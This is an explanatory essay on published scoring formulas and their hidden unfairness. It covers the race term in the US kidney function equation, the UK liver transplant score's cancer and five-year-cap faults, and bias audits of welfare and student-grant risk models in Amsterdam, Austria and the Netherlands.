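Researchers usually publish medical formulas in journals, whereas Rudin and colleagues had to work out part of the COMPAS formula from its scores. But a published formula can still do harm for years. In the United States, an equation for estimating kidney function gave Black patients healthier results than white patients with identical blood tests, because of a single number that anyone could read in the formula. In the UK, a score that ranks people waiting for a liver predicted longer survival for patients with cancer, a problem that no single number in the formula shows.

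### One number in the kidney equation

Kidney doctors want to know a patient's glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. A healthy young adult has a GFR of about 100, and people often start dialysis below 15. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

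Levey, Stevens and colleagues published a widely used equation for this in *A New Equation to Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2009):

eGFR = 141 × min(C/k, 1)^a × max(C/k, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

C is the creatinine level in mg/dL. For men k is 0.9 and a is −0.411, and for women k is 0.7 and a is −0.329. The min and max factors give the curve one slope below k and another above it. The last factor raises the estimate by 15.9% for every patient recorded as Black.

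For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the first factors give 141 × 0.194 × 0.680, or 18.5. If his record lists him as Black, the laboratory multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 21.5. Under American transplant rules, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney when his GFR is 20 or less. A white man with this blood test therefore qualifies, but a Black man doesn't until his creatinine reaches about 3.7. If both men's estimates without the race term were falling by 2 points a year, the Black man would qualify about 16 months after the white man.

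The race term came from patient data. In 1999, Levey, Bosch and colleagues fitted an earlier equation to 1,628 patients with kidney disease, 197 of them Black. At the same measured GFR, the Black patients had higher creatinine on average, which the researchers attributed to greater average muscle mass, citing earlier studies. A common version of that equation raised Black patients' estimates by 21%. The 2009 equation used records from 8,254 people and still found a difference, though a smaller one.

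### The case against the term and the case for it

Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, stopped using the race term in 2017. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) made a wider challenge, collecting formulas with race terms from across medicine. One heart failure score adds three points for patients who are not Black, so Black patients look less likely to die in hospital. A calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women. Its developers released a version without race in 2021.

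Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones argued that the race term in the kidney function equation could delay specialist care and transplant listing for Black patients, who already have higher rates of kidney failure. They suggested asking whether the evidence for any race term is sound, whether a plausible cause explains the racial difference, and whether using the term would reduce or worsen health inequities. They could make this critique by reading the terms because they were published.

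The race term in kidney function equations has usually been explained by differences in muscle mass. Hsu, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (2021), using data from 1,248 people with kidney disease. The difference in creatinine between Black and other participants remained after adjusting for body composition and other factors that affect creatinine, so the usual explanation did not account for it.

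The argument for keeping the race term is that the estimates are less accurate without it. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared several equations with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people whose records were not used for fitting. The table gives the median error in GFR points.

| | Black participants | Other participants |
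|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

An estimate that is too low can also hurt a patient. Doctors avoid metformin, a common diabetes drug, below a GFR of 30, and they reduce the doses of many other medicines as the estimate falls. Hospitals turn away would-be kidney donors whose function looks poor, and many Black patients depend on relatives to donate. Diao, Wu and colleagues calculated in *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* (2021) that removing the race term would raise the share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.9% to 18.4%. Some of those newly diagnosed would get earlier care, but others would not have needed the diagnosis. Neil Powe, a physician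 who raised such concerns in 2020, later co-chaired the task force that recommended the 2021 equation.

The table also shows that refitting did not bring the two groups closer together. The gap between the median errors for Black and other participants was 3.2 points with the race term, 7.6 with the term deleted, and 7.5 with the refitted 2021 equation. Refitting spreads the error over both groups, so Black patients now look somewhat sicker than they are and everyone else looks somewhat healthier. An equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex seems unable to reduce the gap much below 7.5 points, so somebody has to decide on non-statistical grounds which group carries the error.

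The 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 gets 19.8 from the 2021 equation whatever his race, so he qualifies. A white man of the same age with a creatinine of 3.4 qualified under the old equation, with an estimate of 19.2, but would not qualify under the new one, with an estimate of 20.5. Also testing for cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle, reduces the problem. Inker and colleagues found that equations without race were more accurate, and had smaller differences between the groups, when they used both creatinine and cystatin C rather than creatinine alone. The cystatin C test costs more, and not every laboratory offers it.

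### Giving back waiting time

In 2022, the national transplant network required American hospitals to stop using race-based estimates for kidney listing. From January 2023, it also required them to review the records of Black candidates already on the list. If a hospital could document that a candidate would have qualified earlier without the race term, the network moved the start of that person's waiting time to the earlier date.

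The United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that ran the network, reported that more than 14,300 Black candidates had received an earlier date by mid-March 2024. They gained about two years on average, and more than 2,800 of them had since had a transplant. These figures are an unusually direct measure of how much one term in a formula can matter, but they leave out people whom doctors never referred because their results looked too good, and those who died before the correction. The correction added no kidneys, so some patients who had been ahead of these candidates now wait longer.

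By then, the term had been in print for more than twenty years. People could find it with existing methods, but they needed a reason to object to it.

### How the liver score works

The liver score is more complicated. Until 2018, the UK offered most livers by region, and doctors at each transplant centre gave priority to the patients in greatest need. They judged need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a short formula based on four blood results.

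NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how this changed. In 2013, a working group looked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after joining the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals to patients. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, though they may not live long afterwards. Ranking by utility puts first those who will live longest with the new liver, so the sickest may die waiting. Ranking by benefit combines the two, based on how much life the transplant adds.

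The new scheme began on 20 March 2018. A liver from an adult donor who died by brain-stem criteria goes first to emergencies and a few other priority groups. After that, a computer usually calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every other eligible adult in the country and offers the liver to whoever scores highest. A random draw sends one liver in ten to a separate list of people with less common reasons for a transplant, ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the patient.

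The score comes from two sets of survival models. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, call the model of survival on the waiting list M1 and the model of survival after a transplant M2. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, count 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, which makes 28 variables. The calculation amounts to

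TBS = (expected years alive with this liver) − (expected years alive without a transplant)

with both terms counted only over the next five years. If S₂(t) is the chance of being alive *t* years after getting this liver, and S₁(t) the chance of being alive *t* years from now without one, then

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₂(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt

Each integral is the average number of years, out of five, that a patient like this one would live. The British Liver Trust gives a simpler version, the difference between two chances of being alive in five years. The argument below applies to both versions.

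This set of regressions is transparent in form, but in practice few people could read it. The allocation policy lists the inputs without their weights, and the charity PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, complained that the weight of each variable was unclear. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the score as too complex for doctors or patients to follow in their heads, but note that its regressions are an interpretable kind of model.

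### Cancer that seemed to lengthen life

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, reported that the waiting-list model predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, so the patients with cancer ranked lower. Narayanan and colleagues quote a finding that the model "rarely allocated" livers to patients with cancer during the scheme's first three years, excluding a pause during the pandemic.

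A reader of the pneumonia model could see that its asthma term was negative. The liver score has no equivalent cancer term, because its developers had separate data on patients with and without cancer and fitted a model to each set. Using separate models can hide a fault. Suppose, for example, that both models estimate the chance of surviving a year as b^exp(w × s), where *s* measures how badly the liver is failing. The numbers in this example are invented.

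| | Without cancer | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| b (one-year survival when s = 0) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| w (effect of a failing liver) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One-year survival when s = 2 | 59% | 78% |

Each of these weights looks reasonable. A failing liver raises the predicted risk of death in both models, and a patient with cancer starts from lower predicted survival than one without. But the cancer model gives less weight to liver failure, so among the very sick patients who compete for transplants, cancer appears to add 19 percentage points to the chance of surviving a year. Finding this requires putting the same patient through both models and comparing the results. The real score has many weights in each model, so the check involves simulating a range of patients. Narayanan and colleagues think this is why the problem went unnoticed for so long.

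The fault therefore lay in how the two formulas compare, which neither formula shows. If the developers had fitted one model to everyone, with cancer as an input, it would have had a cancer term to inspect, as the pneumonia GA2M does. Separate models may well have fitted each group better, but they made this comparison hard to see.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the pattern may have arisen because the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in ways the model didn't record. If so, this prediction, like the asthma one, is true in the records but misleading about a given patient.

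Some defenders of the score replied to its critics in *The Lancet* in 2023. According to a reader's summary posted under Narayanan and colleagues' article, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do worse after an early transplant because the cancer comes back, and that the scheme had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first argument is a fair reason not to give every cancer patient top priority, but it supports a lower predicted benefit after transplant, while the disputed prediction was about survival without one. The same reader points out that the old system was also a statistical rule, with fewer variables, and that other correspondents thought MELD, a severity score that many countries use, has its own problems with cancer.

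NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's weights and baseline survival curves on 4 October 2022, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the update to the cancer problem. In their April 2025 joint statement, PSC Support and the other groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

A second repair followed on 23 May 2023, when the scheme's managers set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the term was statistically significant. This is the same kind of edit as deleting the asthma term. The allocation policy from October 2025 still includes inpatient status in its list of 16 patient facts and 6 donor facts. Even this official list would mislead a careful reader, because it has no note that inpatient status makes no difference for most patients.

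### Five years in place of a lifetime

The age problem instead comes from the target variable. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme should increase the number of life-years gained from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. But the models count only the next five years, because the developers lacked longer follow-up data.

Consider two invented patients. Both would live 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant, on average.

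| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying without a transplant, as a yearly rate | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Years alive out of five, without a transplant | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Years alive out of five, with one | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Benefit over five years** | **1.9** | **2.7** |
| Lifetime with a transplant | 35 years | 12 years |
| Lifetime without one | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| **Benefit over a lifetime** | **31.7** | **10** |

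Under the score, the liver goes to the 65-year-old, though the 30-year-old would gain three times as many years. This can happen even if every survival prediction in the table is correct. The older patient is more likely to die soon without a transplant, and the score doesn't count the younger patient's extra decades because they come after year five.

The cap also makes the ranking depend mostly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, which the developers can't have wanted. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so almost everyone's expected survival with a new liver is close to 4.5 years, and that half of the subtraction barely varies. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a score adopted to measure benefit was mostly measuring need.

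Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) modelled the effect of age in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. In the passage that the patient groups quote, they found that predicted benefit was higher for older patients, even those too well to qualify for the transplant list, than for many younger patients with a UKELD above 60, which marks very severe disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

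The newspaper's investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that the score existed. Her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and there was no way to appeal. When she asked for an explanation, officials told her she wouldn't understand. Without having seen the model's formula, she did a small outside audit by changing the inputs to a web calculator, and learned how the score treated people her age. The calculator was built by Ewen Harrison, one of the critics who wrote to *The Lancet*.

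In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned in its submission to the official consultation that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group could identify the problem from what the models would predict, without a simulation or the weights. Narayanan and colleagues argue that public discussion of such systems concentrates on the inputs, when the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness. The current policy, for example, lists the inputs in a table but defines the score by "expected survival" without mentioning five years. An American score of health needs went wrong in a related way, because its developers trained it to predict cost.

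The capped target isn't obviously unfair, however. A lifetime target would put young adults ahead of nearly everyone over 60 and would rely on forecasts decades ahead, which doctors can't make well. The 2015 submission also argued that younger patients have careers and families ahead of them and more to contribute to society. In a survey of 172 British adults by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, only 21.2% thought predicted contribution to society should count in allocating livers, while 91.9% accepted giving a patient lower priority because of a medical prediction. The cap is still a problem because it settled a moral question as a side effect of which data were available. Allen and colleagues' 2024 paper discusses the five-year limit but, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, does not mention that the limit puts younger patients lower on the list.

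Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies: collecting better data, adjusting the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what society thinks is right, or removing age as an input. They like the last one least. Removing age would be easy for anyone to understand and would stop the model from treating youth as a sign that a patient can wait, but the model would still not count survival beyond the fifth year.

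### Whether the scheme saved lives

Allen and colleagues give the main evidence for the score. Before the launch, they fitted M1 and M2 to national registry data, then simulated allocating livers to a separate group of patients under M1 alone, M2 alone and the combined score. They compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life, and the combined score did best. In the first two years of real use, 68% of livers from brain-dead donors were offered to adults and larger children through the score. Compared with the period before, deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), patients lived longer from the date they joined the list (p = 0.005), and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

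The longer record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 review, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list in the years before the scheme, compared with 6 to 12% in the years since. Within two years of joining, the share was 12 to 14% before and 9 to 14% since. Survival at 90 days and at one year after a transplant did not change significantly. These figures include the pandemic, when several centres closed for a time, so the worst years may have little to do with the score.

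Nobody can say how much of the early improvement was due to the formula. In 2018 the UK changed the ranking and also began sharing livers nationally, which could by itself have helped very sick patients in regions with few donors. Narayanan and colleagues think that national sharing, or a better measure of need, is a more plausible explanation for the fall in deaths than the prediction of benefit. I think the fall in deaths is a good reason to prefer the 2018 scheme to the one it replaced. It is a weak answer to the critics, because the overall death rate can fall while cancer patients and young adults do worse.

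In the 2025 review, the age mix of people joining the waiting list did not change significantly between 2017 and 2025 (p = 0.40), but the age mix of adults and children receiving livers from brain-dead donors did (p = 0.00066). The test doesn't show which ages gained or lost, or what caused the change.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to answer a survey in March. In April the seven patient groups sent their joint statement, which 103 people signed within a week. It asked for a published and peer-reviewed algorithm, a review of the weight given to age, and some consideration of quality of life. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but sleep on the sofa. A score based on the risk of death gives little weight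 to a patient like that, because years of illness without dying count as good survival.

In September, officials presented draft recommendations to patients. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the reply of a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties and thirties, sets out what they were:

- a score based on need, with clinical factors beyond UKELD and measures of quality of life
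- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- an appeals process, to start immediately
- a public tool with which people can calculate their own scores
- a simpler design that officials can update quickly

The first recommendation would replace benefit with need as the official goal. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the cap had already made the score mostly a measure of need, but patients would at least know what the score was for. A need score can still favour older people, who are more likely to die soon, so the recommendation on age matters as much as the change of goal.

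PSC Support cites the review's finding that changes agreed for the scheme had not been made after more than five years. Until a new system is shown to be fair, the charity wants centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors have used these livers to help patients left waiting under the score.

In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were working out what effect the recommendations would have. The review committee finished by the end of the year. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that implementation would come next, led by Lisa Mumford, who heads the organisation's transplant statistics, and Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who reported the cancer fault in *The Lancet*.

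## What did audits of welfare and employment scores find?

Public agencies score people who apply for welfare, look for work or claim student grants, usually to decide whom to help or investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a Dutch national risk profile for childcare benefits that led to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021.

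Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and set out to avoid that kind of harm. The model would score each new welfare application and flag the ones that deserved investigation, a job caseworkers had done until then. An investigation is unpleasant even for people who have made no mistake. Officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and turn up at their homes, and payments may come late. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It estimated that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

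### A model chosen because people could read it

The city chose an EBM over more opaque models, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an overview by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The model's 15 inputs included the applicant's total assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

Leaving these facts out does not remove their influence, because other inputs can act as proxies for them. European law treats some uses of proxies as indirect discrimination. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2012 Spanish pension case. The pension rules treated part-time workers differently without mentioning sex. Because more than 80% of Spain's part-time workers were women, the EU's Court of Justice found that the rules discriminated indirectly.

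Amsterdam's team left out postcodes because they could act as proxies. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to shorten the list of inputs and to drop age. The council still opposed the project and asked the city in March 2022 to stop it, arguing that using a model to score every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

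Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in the 3,400 past investigations used as training data. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" left room for personal judgement, so the model may have learned the habits of the staff who applied it. Cases with that label were also overrepresented, making up more than half of the training data, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

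The city flagged every applicant with a score above 0.56. By a rough calculation, a score of 0.56 may have meant a risk of only about 9%. The calculation assumes that half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants deserved investigation, and that the two groups were otherwise alike. Every real applicant's score would then be too high by 2.59 in log-odds. Correcting for this lowers a score of 0.56 from 0.24 to −2.35 in log-odds, which gives the 9% risk. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only people who were more likely than not to deserve investigation.

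### The first test

Before using the model, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

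The city had disclosed its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, but European data protection law prevented it from handing over applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. This arrangement requires some trust in the city. It could not reproduce its own split between training and test records, and some of its figures for the later version of the model differ from those in its published bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

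The original model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. Among people who did not deserve an investigation, it flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch. From these and the other published rates it is possible to work out what happened to every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
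| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

In this table, 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Those shares are close to the mix in the training data but far above 7%, so the error rates may not carry over to ordinary applications.

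### Four ways to be fair

Whether the model was biased depends on which of these people one counts. Lighthouse Reports compares four measures:

| Measure | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of everyone did the model flag? | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | What share of everyone did it wrongly flag? | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those not worth investigating, what share did it flag? | 43.9% | 25.9% |
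| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share was not worth investigating? | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but unfair to Dutch applicants by the fourth, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. Someone could have defended the original model by citing only the fourth measure. ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS disagreed in the same way, each relying on a different measure.

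Amsterdam chose the false positive share as its fairness measure because investigating people without cause harms them, and the city wanted every group to bear an equal part of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too focused on the model's efficiency.

The measures conflict because a larger share of the non-Dutch group deserves investigation. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that does not deserve investigation, which is 40.3% for the non-Dutch and 53.0% for the Dutch. If the city had met its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the false positive rate would have been 34.7% for the non-Dutch and 26.4% for the Dutch. A non-Dutch applicant who did not deserve investigation would therefore still have been more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

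Equalising the false positive rate at 26.4% instead would wrongly flag 10.6% of all non-Dutch applicants and 14% of all Dutch applicants, which fails the city's own test, this time to the disadvantage of Dutch applicants. If the model also caught 45% of the applicants who should be flagged in each group, 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, against 40% on Dutch applicants. Even an error-free model would fail statistical parity, because it would flag 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants.

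Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict when it writes that less bias by one definition always means more by another. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would at first have improved three of the four measures and worsened only the false discovery rate. Those three measures would have started to conflict with one another later, when the gaps were small.

All the error measures also depend on the accuracy of the labels. If caseworkers had been too quick to call non-Dutch applications suspicious, some of the 354 "correct" flags would be mistakes. If one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants labelled suspicious did not deserve the label, and the model flagged them as often as the rest, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 40.0% instead of 33.3%, and the gap in their favour would disappear. Testing against the same labels can't detect such errors, and the same problem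 affects the arrest records behind the COMPAS comparisons.

### Reweighting

The team tried to remove the bias by changing how much each training case counted. Among applicants who deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants who did not deserve investigation.

In a hypothetical set of cases, 300 of 500 non-Western cases deserve investigation, and 200 of 500 Western cases do. The developer gives a weight of 0.83 to each non-Western case that deserves investigation and each Western case that doesn't, and a weight of 1.25 to all the others. Each group now has a weighted total of about 250 cases that deserve investigation and 250 that don't, so nationality no longer predicts the label. A variable that was useful only as a proxy for nationality is no longer useful, and its curve should flatten.

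This worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, whose errors the city had measured for comparison. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The new weights also widened the gap in the false discovery rate, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the new weights widened that gap too. The city had not checked for this, because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials about this type of problem in a letter, arguing that the new weights might help migrants overall but leave the model unfair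 to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The pilot

The city then used the model on real applications, but accounts differ on the months. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August 2023. The city's own entry in a government database, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July, with an end date in September. The entry describes the pilot as still under way, so its months may be the planned ones. June to August is better supported because Lighthouse Reports worked with the city's results.

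The model ran on nearly 1,600 applications. It was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and an investigation was about as likely to find something as when caseworkers decided whom to investigate. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which fits the calculation above. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. It was also the only fault that someone reading the model might have foreseen, because the baseline learned from these training cases would correspond to a risk of about 50%, far too high for ordinary applicants.

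The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the difference is only about 22 people, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in nine. If the model made more mistakes than this, the evidence of bias would be stronger. Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in the training records, in which case weights that balanced the old cases would not balance the new ones.

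Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, but conceded that the city could not be certain the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that the pilot was ending. The Lighthouse Reports overview dates the project's end to the fall of 2024, but its longer account and the Pulitzer Center's both give November 2023. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

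The decision returned the work to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back to the old process was also a choice, since nobody had corrected it. After an update in September 2025, the Algorithm Register entry still listed more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics among the model's advantages, a claim that had been true of the tests before the pilot.

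### Counting errors and reading curves

Both times the city found bias in Smart Check, it did so by counting the model's errors in each group. The model was biased even though the city had chosen a readable one, and its curves did not reveal the bias.

A curve shows the effect of each value of an input, but bias also depends on how many people in each group have that value. In an invented example, a curve adds 0.40 to the log-odds of anyone with three or more addresses on file. If 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 15% of Dutch applicants have that many, the input adds an average of 0.16 to non-Dutch scores and 0.06 to Dutch scores. A reader of the curve sees only the 0.40, which looks reasonable for a fraud model. Small differences like this across several inputs could add up to a large gap in how often the two groups are flagged, even if no curve looks suspicious.

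Amsterdam deliberately removed the terms for nationality and gender from its model, so readers could not inspect them as they could the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Following Caruana's advice to keep a suspicious input during training and delete its term afterwards would have exposed some of the bias, but the city would have found it hard to justify scoring people by nationality, even temporarily.

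After the count, the curves could still have helped explain the gap between groups. Anyone with the model and a table of applicants can average each curve's contribution within each group and see which inputs account for the gap, which is much harder with a black box.

Counting a model's errors requires data on outcomes, which agencies seldom share. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* describes how journalists investigated a welfare fraud model that the consulting firm Accenture built for Rotterdam. The city gave them the model file after a year of negotiation. It also gave them the training data by accident, in the source code of some charts. With both, the journalists could show how much a single fact, such as being a parent, changed a person's score, and that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Rotterdam used the model from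 2017 to 2021 and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for bias against vulnerable groups.

### A deduction anyone could read

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, used sex directly in its formula for scoring job seekers. The score sorted them into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, and the service planned to concentrate expensive support, such as training courses, on the middle group. In 2018 Synthesis Forschung, the research firm that built the score, published a methods paper with the weights of one version, a logistic regression. In that version, being a woman lowered the predicted log-odds of finding work by 0.14. Caring for children or relatives lowered them by another 0.15, but only for women.

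If a man scored 50%, a woman with otherwise identical data would score 46.5%, or 42.8% if she had care duties. Depending on her score without it, the deduction could move a woman from the top group to the middle one, where she would get more help, or from the middle group to the bottom one, where she would get less.

Newspapers and researchers noticed the negative weight for women soon after publication, without needing an audit, and debated whether it was acceptable. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended the weight as an accurate description of a labour market that treats women worse. As with the asthma pattern, matching the records did not make it a good basis for decisions. Even if the weight had been deleted, part of the pattern could have remained through other inputs, such as a woman's shorter record of employment.

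The legal dispute was about data protection instead. Austria's data protection authority banned the score in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch, because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back for the lower court to establish how much counsellors' decisions depended on the score. If the score was decisive, it could fall under the EU's restrictions on automated decisions. None of the three rulings decided whether a score may deduct points for being a woman.

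### Three plain criteria

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used an even simpler formula, and its fault stayed hidden for over ten years. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO scored more than 350,000 students who received a grant for living away from their parents, to decide whom to check for false addresses. Holstege and colleagues print the whole calculation:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

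The education factor is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points range from 120, for a student aged 15 to 18 with the same postcode as the parents, to 5, for a student aged 25 or older who lives more than 50 km away. The adjustment adds as many as 30 points when the student's age differs between official records. A total of 60 or more is high risk.

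A 21-year-old who lives 3 km from home gets 65 points. The same person would score 78 in lower vocational education and 52 at university, and only the 78 counts as high risk.

The criteria had appeared in letters to parliament and in court rulings since 2012, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report that DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit. The report found no sign that members of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias in the criteria. The record may be incomplete, because the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* ran a headline saying that DUO had ignored warnings of discrimination in its fraud checks. DUO itself examined the formula in 2019, after the childcare scandal, but only for direct discrimination. It correctly found none, because the formula contains nothing about origin.

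There was also little evidence for the weights. DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found that 3.6% and 3.8% of them had misused the grant, or about 14 and 11 people. Algorithm Audit found that these samples gave some support for distance as a criterion but too little for education or age. DUO's whole selection process found misuse far more often than random checks did, in 38.9% of its 2014 checks. But that figure reflects both the formula and the staff's own choices, so it can't show that each criterion helped.

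The first warning came in 2023, when journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom a group of lawyers had defended against DUO had a migration background. Clients of a few lawyers are a poor sample, but the figure was extreme enough for the government to order investigations. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before anyone had measured the effect directly.

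The measurement followed in May, when Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals for where the students and their parents were born. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which covers 248,650 students from 2014, reports that the formula rated students with a non-European migration background high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Students with that background were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found nothing wrong.

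The addendum also shows how the criteria acted as proxies for a non-European background. Students with this background made up 22% of all grant recipients, but 63.3% of those in lower vocational education and 13.2% of those at university. They were 42.1% of the students living within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11.1% of those living more than 50 km away. The age criterion partly offset the other two, because these students were older on average and the formula gave older students fewer points.

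In 2019 the same ratio was only 0.9, which could have misled someone into concluding that there was no problem with the formula. Students automatically scored zero if their parents' address was unknown, which was common among those born outside Europe, some of them refugees. Children of non-European migrants who were born in the Netherlands were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories that year.

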